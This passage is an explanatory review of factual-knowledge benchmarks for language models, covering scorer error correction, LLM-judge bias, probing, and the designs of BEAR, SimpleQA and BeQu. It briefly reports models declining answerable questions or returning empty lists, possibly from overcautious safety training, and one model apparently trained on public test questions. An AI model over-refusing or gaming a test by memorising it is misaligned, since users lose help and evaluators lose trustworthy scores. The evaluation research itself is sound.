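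Outdated reference answers alone probably couldn't produce a 15-point difference in $a$. In *When Benchmarks Age*, under 3 percent of all questions had an outdated answer. Answer format can produce a much larger difference. If exact match accepted no false answers in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT's $a$ was about 0.18 without worked examples and 0.45 with them. A smaller difference can reverse a close ranking. With true shares of 80 and 78 percent, the better model scores lower if its $a$ is 0.87 and the other's is 0.90.

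*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in real data where LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models. On the biology questions of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower and another 11.5 points lower. For the first judge, $a - b$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Judges should do much better on T-REx, where they compare one short answer with another, so a reversal this large is unlikely there.

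A scorer with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested a program that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. Its overall F1 was 0.916 on 288 responses, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent depending on the wording of the user's prompt. On 300 matched cases, one wording raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one according to the program, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with a margin of error that included zero. Those labels came from another language model, so they may contain errors too.

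Averaging over several benchmarks helps only if their errors are independent. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found answer-key mistakes from older datasets reappearing unchanged in newer ones, sometimes in many variants. LAMA, LAMA-UHN and fmeval all take facts from T-REx, so a model that does badly on all three may be losing marks because of the same faulty reference answers.

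### Measuring the error rates by hand

To estimate $a$ and $b$, a tester draws a random sample of the model's outputs and has people check whether each one is true. The checkers need to consult outside sources, because comparing the output with the reference answer would repeat the benchmark's mistakes. They also shouldn't see the program's mark. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have biased people towards agreeing with it.

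If the sample contains $m_1$ true and $m_0$ false answers, then $\hat a$ is the share of the $m_1$ that the program accepted and $\hat b$ the share of the $m_0$ that it accepted. Putting these into the formula gives the corrected estimate

$$\hat k = \frac{S - \hat b}{\hat a - \hat b}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. Its approximate variance, for a benchmark with $n$ questions, is

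$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat k) \approx \frac{\dfrac{S(1-S)}{n} + \hat k^2\,\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{m_1} + (1-\hat k)^2\,\dfrac{\hat b(1-\hat b)}{m_0}}{(\hat a - \hat b)^2}.$$

Suppose a model scores 0.69 on 32,000 prompts and people check 200 of its outputs. They find 160 true answers, of which the program accepted 136, and 40 false ones, of which it accepted 2. The estimates are $\hat a = 0.85$ and $\hat b = 0.05$, and the corrected share is 80 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is about 5.8 points, almost all of it from the hand-checked sample. The estimate of $b$ is especially weak because it is based on only two accepted answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent.

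In this example, the correction does slightly worse than the hand-checked sample alone, which also gives 80 percent, with a margin of 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels alone.

A different correction gives a smaller margin from the same 200 checks. The program wrongly rejected 24 answers and wrongly accepted 2, so it undercounted by 22 in 200, or 11 points. Adding 11 points to the score of 69 gives 80 percent again, but the margin falls to 4.8 points. This method requires the sample to have about the same share of true answers as the whole test, which a random sample from the same model should have. The Rogan–Gladen correction only requires that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, so it still works if the tester deliberately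 included extra false answers in the sample.

Small samples can make the Rogan–Gladen correction useless. In the study of recommenders, one of the error rates for a film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Crayton had 48 checked responses for each prompt wording, and the correction changed one difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a 95 percent interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

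Each model needs its own hand-checked sample for estimating $\hat a$ and $\hat b$. In Fiedler's biology comparison, using one model's estimates for the other put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen according to one judge and 22 points behind according to the other, which was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. With 200 checks per model, each score has a margin of 4.8 points and the difference has a margin of almost 7, so a hand check of this size can't settle a close ranking.

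### Near the top of the scale

With $a = 0.85$, a model that answers every question truly scores only 85 percent. The share of rejected answers that are true is $k(1-a)/(1-S)$, which gives the following figures for the same illustrative rates:

| Questions answered truly | Score | Rejected answers that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 6% |
| 60% | 53% | 19% |
| 80% | 69% | 39% |
| 95% | 81% | 75% |

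Nearly all the answers rejected from a model of BERT's strength are wrong, but when a model answers 95 percent of the questions truly, three quarters of its rejected answers are true. *KAIO* (2025), which presents a set of difficult Korean questions built partly for this reason, argues that above about 80 percent, a difference such as 85 against 90 probably reflects flaws in the dataset more than ability. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) similarly argues that in tests of which meaning a word has in a sentence, the few percent of wrong labels decide the order of the leading systems when their scores are within a point of each other.

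A very high score can be suspicious. If 5 percent of a benchmark's reference answers are false and it accepts no others, a model that always answers correctly can't score above 95 percent, so a model that scores 98 percent must be giving some of the false answers. The paper on word meanings describes how to test for this by correcting the faulty labels and checking whether accuracy falls on those items. It would fall for a model that had memorized the published labels, because the model would keep giving the old answers.

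### Is a cloze score a lower bound?

Petroni and colleagues defended LAMA's handwritten templates by arguing that the benchmark's scores are a lower bound on what a model knows. Let $k$ now be the share of facts the model knows, $a$ the chance that it earns the mark for a fact it knows, and $b$ the chance that it earns the mark for one it doesn't. Their claim is then that $S \le k$. If $b = 0$, this is always true, because $S = ka$. An unlucky template then lowers $a$, which can only make the score too low.

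Jiang and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on the wording of the prompt. For football players' positions, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised BERT-base's score by 23.2 points. Across LAMA's T-REx relations, BERT-base scored 31.1 percent with the handwritten templates, but for 52.6 percent of the facts at least one of the collected prompts produced the right answer. The handwritten-template score therefore looks like a very loose lower bound on what the model knows, although trying dozens of prompts also gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

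When guesses can be marked correct, the bound holds only if $k \ge b/(1-a+b)$. With $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.05$, the model has to know at least a quarter of the facts. But $b$ varies between relations. If a model can guess half of the native languages correctly by always answering French, the threshold for that relation rises to 77 percent, and a model that knows less than that will score higher than the share of facts it knows.

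Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, questioned the bound. They developed OptiPrompt, which raised BERT-base's score to 48.6 percent. None of the training facts used to tune its prompts appear in LAMA, but the tuning could still have contributed to the gain. To check, they also tuned prompts for a network with BERT's design but random parameters. Although this network had learned nothing from text, it got some of LAMA's facts right with the tuned prompts.

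The training facts contain patterns that also hold in LAMA. A simple classifier that used only the words in the subject's name scored 24.6 percent. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into 10,546 "easy" facts, which such a classifier or a BERT model with random starting parameters could predict from the training facts, and 23,493 "hard" ones, which they couldn't. OptiPrompt beat the handwritten templates by 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts suggests that tuned prompts bring out some knowledge the templates miss, although Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may also be predictable from patterns.

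This is strong evidence against reading a tuned prompt's score as a lower bound. It is weaker evidence against reading a handwritten template's score that way, because handwritten templates involve no training facts, but BERT can still guess from the names and favorite answers it learned in its own training. Petroni and colleagues could reply that they define knowing a fact as being able to predict its object, so a correct guess counts as knowledge. The bound then holds by definition, but it no longer measures how many facts the model has learned.

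### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

A correct rejection can also mislead, because a model that gives a false answer may still have the fact stored. Correcting $a$ and $b$ cannot detect this, since people checking the output would also call the answer false.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions made from Wikidata triples about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had an LLM judge mark them, and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. They then measured how well a scoring method separates the correct answers $A$ from the incorrect ones $\bar A$:

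$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|\bar A|}\sum_{x \in A}\sum_{y \in \bar A} \mathbb{1}[s(x) > s(y)],$$

where $s$ is the score given to an answer. $K$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

The study compared external scores with an internal score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to write an answer or to call that answer true when asked. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states for other questions. The probe's $K$ was higher than the best external score's for every model and relation, by 40 percent on average. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

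In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

Later work disputes how much of this knowledge is hidden. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models whether an answer was valid and compared the strength of "yes" with that of "no". This comparison alone ranked answers almost as well as a probe did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The paper also found that ten surface features of an answer could match or beat a probe on new data, so probes may partly detect what correct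 answers tend to look like. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites further conflicting results, including a finding that predictors trained on the answer histories of several models do about as well as probes of a single model. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did beat a similar true-or-false score, but they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* judges models by what they write instead of using probes. Each of its facts comes from a Wikipedia passage. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers cut the passage off just before the answer and had the model continue it, or asked a question after the same passage. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were correct. It counted as known if it passed the same threshold on four questions asked without the passage, two asking for the object and two for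 the subject. For example, a model should be able to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third without thinking, meaning without writing out intermediate steps before answering. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Small models failed because they had not stored the facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for the version with 27 billion.

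These figures overstate how much a T-REx score would miss. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Those four include reversed questions, which T-REx doesn't include. On questions in the original direction, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts, so it missed about one in six. The passage may also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

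Thinking also changes what a benchmark measures. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that it helps models answer even simple questions that need no chain of reasoning. But when a model invents facts along the way, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that, by default, they don't recall facts as well as they can. Further training improved their recall. A model's score can therefore rise because someone changed a setting or trained it to recall facts better, even if it hasn't learned any new ones.

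## Benchmarks built to avoid these faults

Checking by hand can correct a score, but it has to be repeated for every model, so a benchmark with fewer faults would be better. Researchers have tried to build one by filtering Wikidata's triples more strictly, having people write and check new questions, or dropping the questions and having the model list every fact it can about a subject.

### BEAR: ranking complete sentences

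Wiland and colleagues built BEAR from a Wikidata dump of 3 January 2022. They started with KAMEL's 234 relations, which two of the researchers separately reviewed, and removed two thirds. They removed relations that had too few facts for a balanced test, had incomplete lists of objects, or change too often, such as a person's residence. They dropped "country" because Wikidata uses it for events, ships, websites and much else, so no single template fits them all.

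Wiland and colleagues drew 40,916 facts from the 78 remaining relations. Within each relation, the answers occur about equally often, and no subject has more than one object. They removed subjects whose names reveal the answer and preferred entities with Wikipedia articles in several languages. They also used GPT-4 to flag answers of the wrong type, such as "president" where the other answers were people's names. That example is from the relation "head of government", so at least one relation whose answers change with elections seems to have remained after the first selection. The version most people use is smaller, with 7,731 facts in 60 relations. For this version, they also removed entities whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023.

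BEAR doesn't compare strings. For each fact, the program writes one complete sentence per possible answer and calculates how probable the model makes each sentence. In the paper's example, the log-likelihoods are:

| Sentence | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
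| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

Kampala ranks first, so the model gets the mark. For a model that writes from left to right, the log-likelihood of a sentence $x$ is the sum over its tokens,

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

For BERT-type models, the program hides the tokens one at a time and adds up their log probabilities. Wiland and colleagues tried averaging them instead, but this gave worse results, probably because it favors long answers. If a model splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", then "ir" is almost certain given the first two pieces, which raises the average.

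This method removes the single-token rule, so Bandar Seri Begawan can be an answer and the same questions work for every model. It also prevents mismatches such as "dogs" for "dog", because the model can only choose from the list. The form of a name on the list can still affect the result, since a model whose training data mostly uses "Tim Cook" may give a low probability to a sentence about "Timothy Donald Cook".

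Llama 2 13B scores 66.9 percent on BEAR and BERT-large scores 19.9, while random choice would score 4.7. When Wiland and colleagues applied the same scoring to the relations that BEAR shares with LAMA, BEAR was harder and the models' scores were closer together. This fits their suspicion that LAMA favors models trained on Wikipedia, an advantage that BEAR reduces but probably doesn't eliminate.

### Guessing from a list

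A list of options makes guessing easier. If a model picks at random from $c$ options whenever it doesn't know a fact, its chance $b$ of an undeserved mark is $1/c$. If it also gets the mark for every fact it knows ($a = 1$), the earlier formula for the share of known facts becomes

$$k = \frac{cS - 1}{c - 1}.$$

Random guessing adds little to a score when there are about 23 options, as in most of BEAR's relations, but models don't guess at random. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) reports that GPT-2 large got 49 percent of BEAR's one-to-one questions right when it chose from five options. It had scored 20 percent in Wiland and colleagues' tests, which used all 60 options. The formula gives a $k$ of 36 percent for the first score and 19 percent for the second, although the model and the relations are the same. GPT-2 large must be able to rule out some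 wrong answers without knowing the right one, which helps much more when there are only four wrong answers.

Kissling and colleagues used BEAR to study how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They tested 29 models with 109 million to 12 billion parameters. They converted each model's log-likelihoods into probabilities that add up to 1 across the options and took the highest as its confidence. They then sorted the answers by confidence, split them into 20 groups of equal size, and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

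| Model | Accuracy | Gap, one wording | Gap, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 19.3% | 45 points | 20 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9% | 19 points | 5 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51.0% | 11 points | 3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 9 points | 5 points |

Most models were too confident, especially BERT and its relatives. The last column combines five wordings of each statement, so an answer that ranks first under only one of them gets a low confidence. This works much better than using a single wording. In another test, the gap between confidence and accuracy stopped changing much once there were about 15 to 20 options, so multiple-choice tests with few options can give inaccurate measures of a model's confidence as well as its knowledge.

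None of these models matches the 66.9 percent that Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, scored in Wiland and colleagues' tests. This may be partly because they are smaller. Most of the newer ones have also been trained to follow instructions, which may make the probability they assign to a plain sentence a poorer guide to what they know. BEAR can't test most of the leading commercial models, because their developers generally don't reveal the probability a model assigns to a sentence supplied by the tester.

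BEAR's exclusions narrow what it measures. It has 60 relations, about a quarter as many as KAMEL. It leaves out relations that can have several correct answers, such as a country's neighbors, so a model's errors about them don't affect its score. The remaining facts are mostly about well-known things and have a single, lasting answer. Wiland and colleagues reviewed the answers by hand but do not estimate how many are still false.

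### SimpleQA: questions that people write and check

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. People wrote the questions from scratch. Each had to have one indisputable answer that wouldn't change, so writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". They also had to link to a page supporting the answer. If all four answers from OpenAI's models were correct, the writer had to start again.

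A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The question stayed only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. To check the result, a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and 56 of these answers didn't match the reference:

- The automatic grader had wrongly rejected 15.
- The third person had answered incompletely in seven cases and misread their own source in six.
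- The other 28 exposed a fault in the question or its reference answer.

Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty. One was about a distance but didn't specify whether it was by road or by air. Another was about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, for which Wikipedia and history.com give different dates.

SimpleQA's check is probably better at finding ambiguous questions than false answers. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. If an article contains a mistake, all three people and a second website may have copied it. SimpleQA avoids Wikidata's missing entries and lost dates, but it still depends heavily on Wikipedia.

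### SimpleQA Verified and the effect of choosing hard questions

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They recorded how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each step:

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
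| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI companies' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered | 1,000 | 55.6 |

SimpleQA was more repetitive than its size suggests. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

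Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12 percent, because their sources conflicted. That is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the selection method probably explains some of the difference. In earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had favored questions that three leading models all answered wrongly. When a reference answer is false, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so selecting for hard questions also selects for faulty ones.

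Cleaner questions and fairer marking raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points. Haas and colleagues then discarded the 73 easiest questions to leave room for improvement, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. The final score of 55.6 is close to the original 55.1 only because these changes roughly canceled out. Scores on such a test depend largely on how many easy questions its makers keep. The selection may also disadvantage particular models. GPT-4o, one of the three models used to pick hard questions, scored 3.5 points lower on the new version.

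Haas and colleagues also revised the instructions for the LLM judge after finding that the old judge often marked long or approximate answers inconsistently. For a question about the number of UN volunteers in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and the judge now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. If a model names several candidates without choosing one, the judge marks the answer "not attempted", whereas containment match would have counted it as correct.

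### Models that decline to answer

SimpleQA's judge gives three marks: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Let $c$ be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and $t$ the share it attempts. The main score is the harmonic mean of $c$ and $c/t$, the accuracy on attempted questions, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{1+t}.$$

A model that attempts every question gets $F = c$. If it declines a question it would have answered wrongly, $t$ falls and $F$ rises. But Wei and colleagues note that the score still rewards some guessing. By the formula, one more guess raises $F$ if its chance of being right is above $F/2$, so a model with a score of 50 percent gains from any guess with more than a 25 percent chance of being right. As an alternative, they suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer.

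The choice of score can change which model looks better, as Haas and colleagues' results show:

| Model | Correct | Attempted | Correct among attempted | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 40.4% | 42.8% | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 96.5% | 23.8% | 23.4 |

o4-mini answered a larger share of the questions correctly than GPT-5 Mini, but it also answered 74 percent of them incorrectly, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Claude Opus 4 was as accurate as GPT-5 when it answered. It may have much less factual knowledge than GPT-5, or it may have declined many questions it could have answered.

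The research group Epoch AI tried to remove this difference by changing its prompt. Since 27 August 2026, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, it has told models that the test is "a guessing game" with no penalty for mistakes. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. The scores are now easier to compare as measures of what models can recall, but a model no longer gets credit for recognizing what it doesn't know. Lucky guesses should matter less than on T-REx, since about 60 percent of the answers are dates, numbers or people's names.

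Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1 percent of SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools score almost 100 percent, so the test measures memory only if the tester turns those tools off. The questions are also public, and Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on them.

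Google has since built another test, FACTS Parametric, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Its questions reflect what many users wanted to know, and its makers kept those that were difficult for models. Each answer must either never change or be tied to a date in the question, as in who was US president in 1995. Wikipedia must support every answer, so the test still omits facts that Wikipedia lacks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes AA-Omniscience in its current index of leading models. That test deducts points for wrong answers, much as Wei and colleagues proposed.

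### BeQu: everything a model can say about a subject

Like LAMA, all of these tests cover only facts that someone chose to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) call this availability bias in *Beyond Questions*. Their benchmark, BeQu, grew out of GPTKB, which Razniewski helped to build. A program builds GPTKB by asking a language model for all the facts it knows about one subject, as triples. The model then picks out the named entities among the objects, and the program asks about each of those in turn. GPTKB v1.5 reached 100 million triples about 6 million entities and cost more than $10,000. Its makers could check only a small sample, using web searches whose results change over time.

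BeQu works with a fixed list of subjects and a fixed collection of documents:

1. Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 random titles from Wikipedia. Each article had to have at least 2,000 characters and its Wikidata entry at least ten statements. Llama 4 Scout, a language model, removed names it rated as ambiguous or uninformative.
2. For each subject, they saved the Wikipedia article and up to 20 pages from a web search.
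3. Llama 4 Scout extracted reference triples from the article and from the search engine's short snippets. On average, a subject has 16.8 triples from Wikipedia and 93.7 from the snippets.
4. The tested model gets the subject's name and a request for all the facts it knows. The prompt says that this may mean 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject and 5 or 10 for a less popular one.
5. An LLM judge, Gemma 4 26B, compares the model's triples with the documents.

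The comparison runs in both directions. Precision is the share of the model's triples that the documents support. For each triple, the judge sees the ten most relevant passages. Recall is the share of the reference triples that follow from the model's list. With $E$ for the model's triples and $B$ for the reference triples,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{e \in E : \text{documents support } e\}|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{b \in B : E \text{ implies } b\}|}{|B|}.$$

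Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026, using 500 of the subjects. To limit the cost, the judge assessed 1,000 triples in each direction per run, and each model had five runs. A selection of the results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
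| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

No model exceeded 35 percent recall. GPT-5 Nano was the most precise model, ahead of the much larger GPT-5.4, but it had one of the lowest recalls. Both results are explained by how few facts it listed, so neither precision nor recall means much alone.

A separate test used 100 entities that don't exist, such as the International Airport of Andorra. A model should return an empty list for each one. GPT-5.4 listed facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. One of the entities is the iPhone 19 Pro, so this part of the benchmark could go out of date.

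### What BeQu's documents and judge miss

A fact outside the documents counts against a model's precision even if it is true. Across all models and runs, the documents contradicted 11.5 percent of the triples and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2 percent. About two thirds of the triples that lowered precision were therefore unconfirmed rather than known to be false. For example, a model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata, but the triple got no credit because the passages mentioned only Kolkata.

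To test the judge, Giordano and Razniewski submitted the reference triples as if a model had written them. The judge accepted 91.5 percent of those from Wikipedia, so a precision near 90 percent may be about the highest the test can show. It accepted only 56.2 percent of the triples from the web. The program often failed to find the right passage for these, and some were off topic. When the researchers replaced the objects of Wikipedia triples with objects from other subjects, the judge accepted only 2.2 percent, though such random errors are easier to spot than a model's plausible ones.

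People agreed with the judge on 80 percent of 200 checks, 84 percent for precision and 75 percent for recall. Some disagreements may only have been about whether a triple was contradicted or unconfirmed, which affects neither score. Others probably lower the recall score, because the judge sometimes gives credit only when the wording nearly matches the reference. For example, one model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but got no credit for the reference fact that it is a branch line.

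The reference list is also incomplete. On average, 20 web documents held 55 percent of the information in 50 documents, and 41 percent of that in 200. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that nobody can practically draw up a definite list of the facts a response should contain. Their own measures, like BeQu, therefore compare a response with a fixed set of texts. As with LAMA, the score covers only the facts on the list, but comparisons between models are safer because all the models are scored against the same list.

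The web pages reduce BeQu's dependence on Wikipedia but don't remove it. Every subject has a Wikipedia article, so people and places that Wikipedia doesn't cover are missing from BeQu too. Wikipedia and Wikidata pages also make up 21 percent of the web documents. If a mistake has spread from Wikipedia to other sites, a model that repeats it will count as precise. If the passages conflict, the judge is instructed to treat the triple as unconfirmed, so even a true answer gets no credit.

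### Why recall is low

A model can know a fact without listing it, and several of Giordano and Razniewski's experiments suggest that this happens often. When they raised Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high, the number of subjects for which it returned nothing fell from 90 to 15 out of 500, and the average number of triples per subject rose from 11 to 23. Recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 percent, while precision fell from 85.3 to 76.9 percent. Some of the gain in recall could come from reasoning that helps the model retrieve facts, but Giordano and Razniewski attribute it mainly to the model stating facts more readily.

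Successive versions of GPT show the same thing. On a sample of 200 subjects, F1 was 0.165 for GPT-5, 0.417 for GPT-5.1, 0.234 for GPT-5.2 and 0.443 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the series, so the drop in F1 from GPT-5.1 probably reflects more cautious answers rather than lost knowledge. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, twice as many as in any other category, perhaps because its safety training discourages statements about individuals.

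The requested length also limits recall. A model that follows the prompt and gives ten facts about an obscure subject can't cover most of a list of about 110. When Giordano and Razniewski changed the numbers in the prompt, GPT-5.4's recall ranged from 20.7 to 27.4 percent. They note that longer lists didn't go with a higher F1 across the 20 models. But this doesn't show that recall is independent of length, because F1 combines precision and recall, and extra facts can lower one while raising the other.

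BeQu also gives every reference triple the same weight, whether it concerns a scientist's main discovery or the street where she lived. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, propose weighting the facts. In their method, an LLM rates how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic. If $w_i$ is the resulting weight of fact $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the response covers it and 0 otherwise, then

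$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose a list has two important facts with a weight of 1 and eight minor ones with a weight of 0.25. A response with only the two important facts has a plain recall of 20 percent and a weighted recall of 50 percent. Jafari and colleagues found that models cover important facts better than the full set of facts. BeQu's low recall may therefore result largely from omitting details that a good short answer would leave out, though the weights add another judgment by a language model.

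BeQu's facts can also become outdated, because its documents date from March 2026. Giordano and Razniewski classified 100 subjects and expected the facts about 25 of them, such as young public figures, to change. Rebuilding the collection is mostly automatic, but each new version would make older scores harder to compare with newer ones.

### The designs side by side

| | BEAR | SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | BeQu |
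|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Balanced answers and no revealing names, but only 60 relations | Varied topics, but questions chosen because certain models failed them | No fixed questions, but every subject has a Wikipedia article |
| Missing facts | Leaves out relations with incomplete lists | Requires a single indisputable answer | Uses documents instead of lists, but true facts outside them earn nothing |
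| Outdated facts | Leaves out most relations that change | Allows only questions with lasting answers | Documents from March 2026; about a quarter of subjects likely to change |
| Wrong facts | No published error rate | About 3% faulty in SimpleQA; the Verified version removes conflicts between sources | Accepts errors that the documents repeat |
| Matching | No strings to compare | LLM judge, with accepted ranges for numbers in the Verified version | LLM judge that agrees with people on 80% of checks |
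| New problem | Options make guessing easier | Scores depend on how often a model declines | Recall depends on caution and length |
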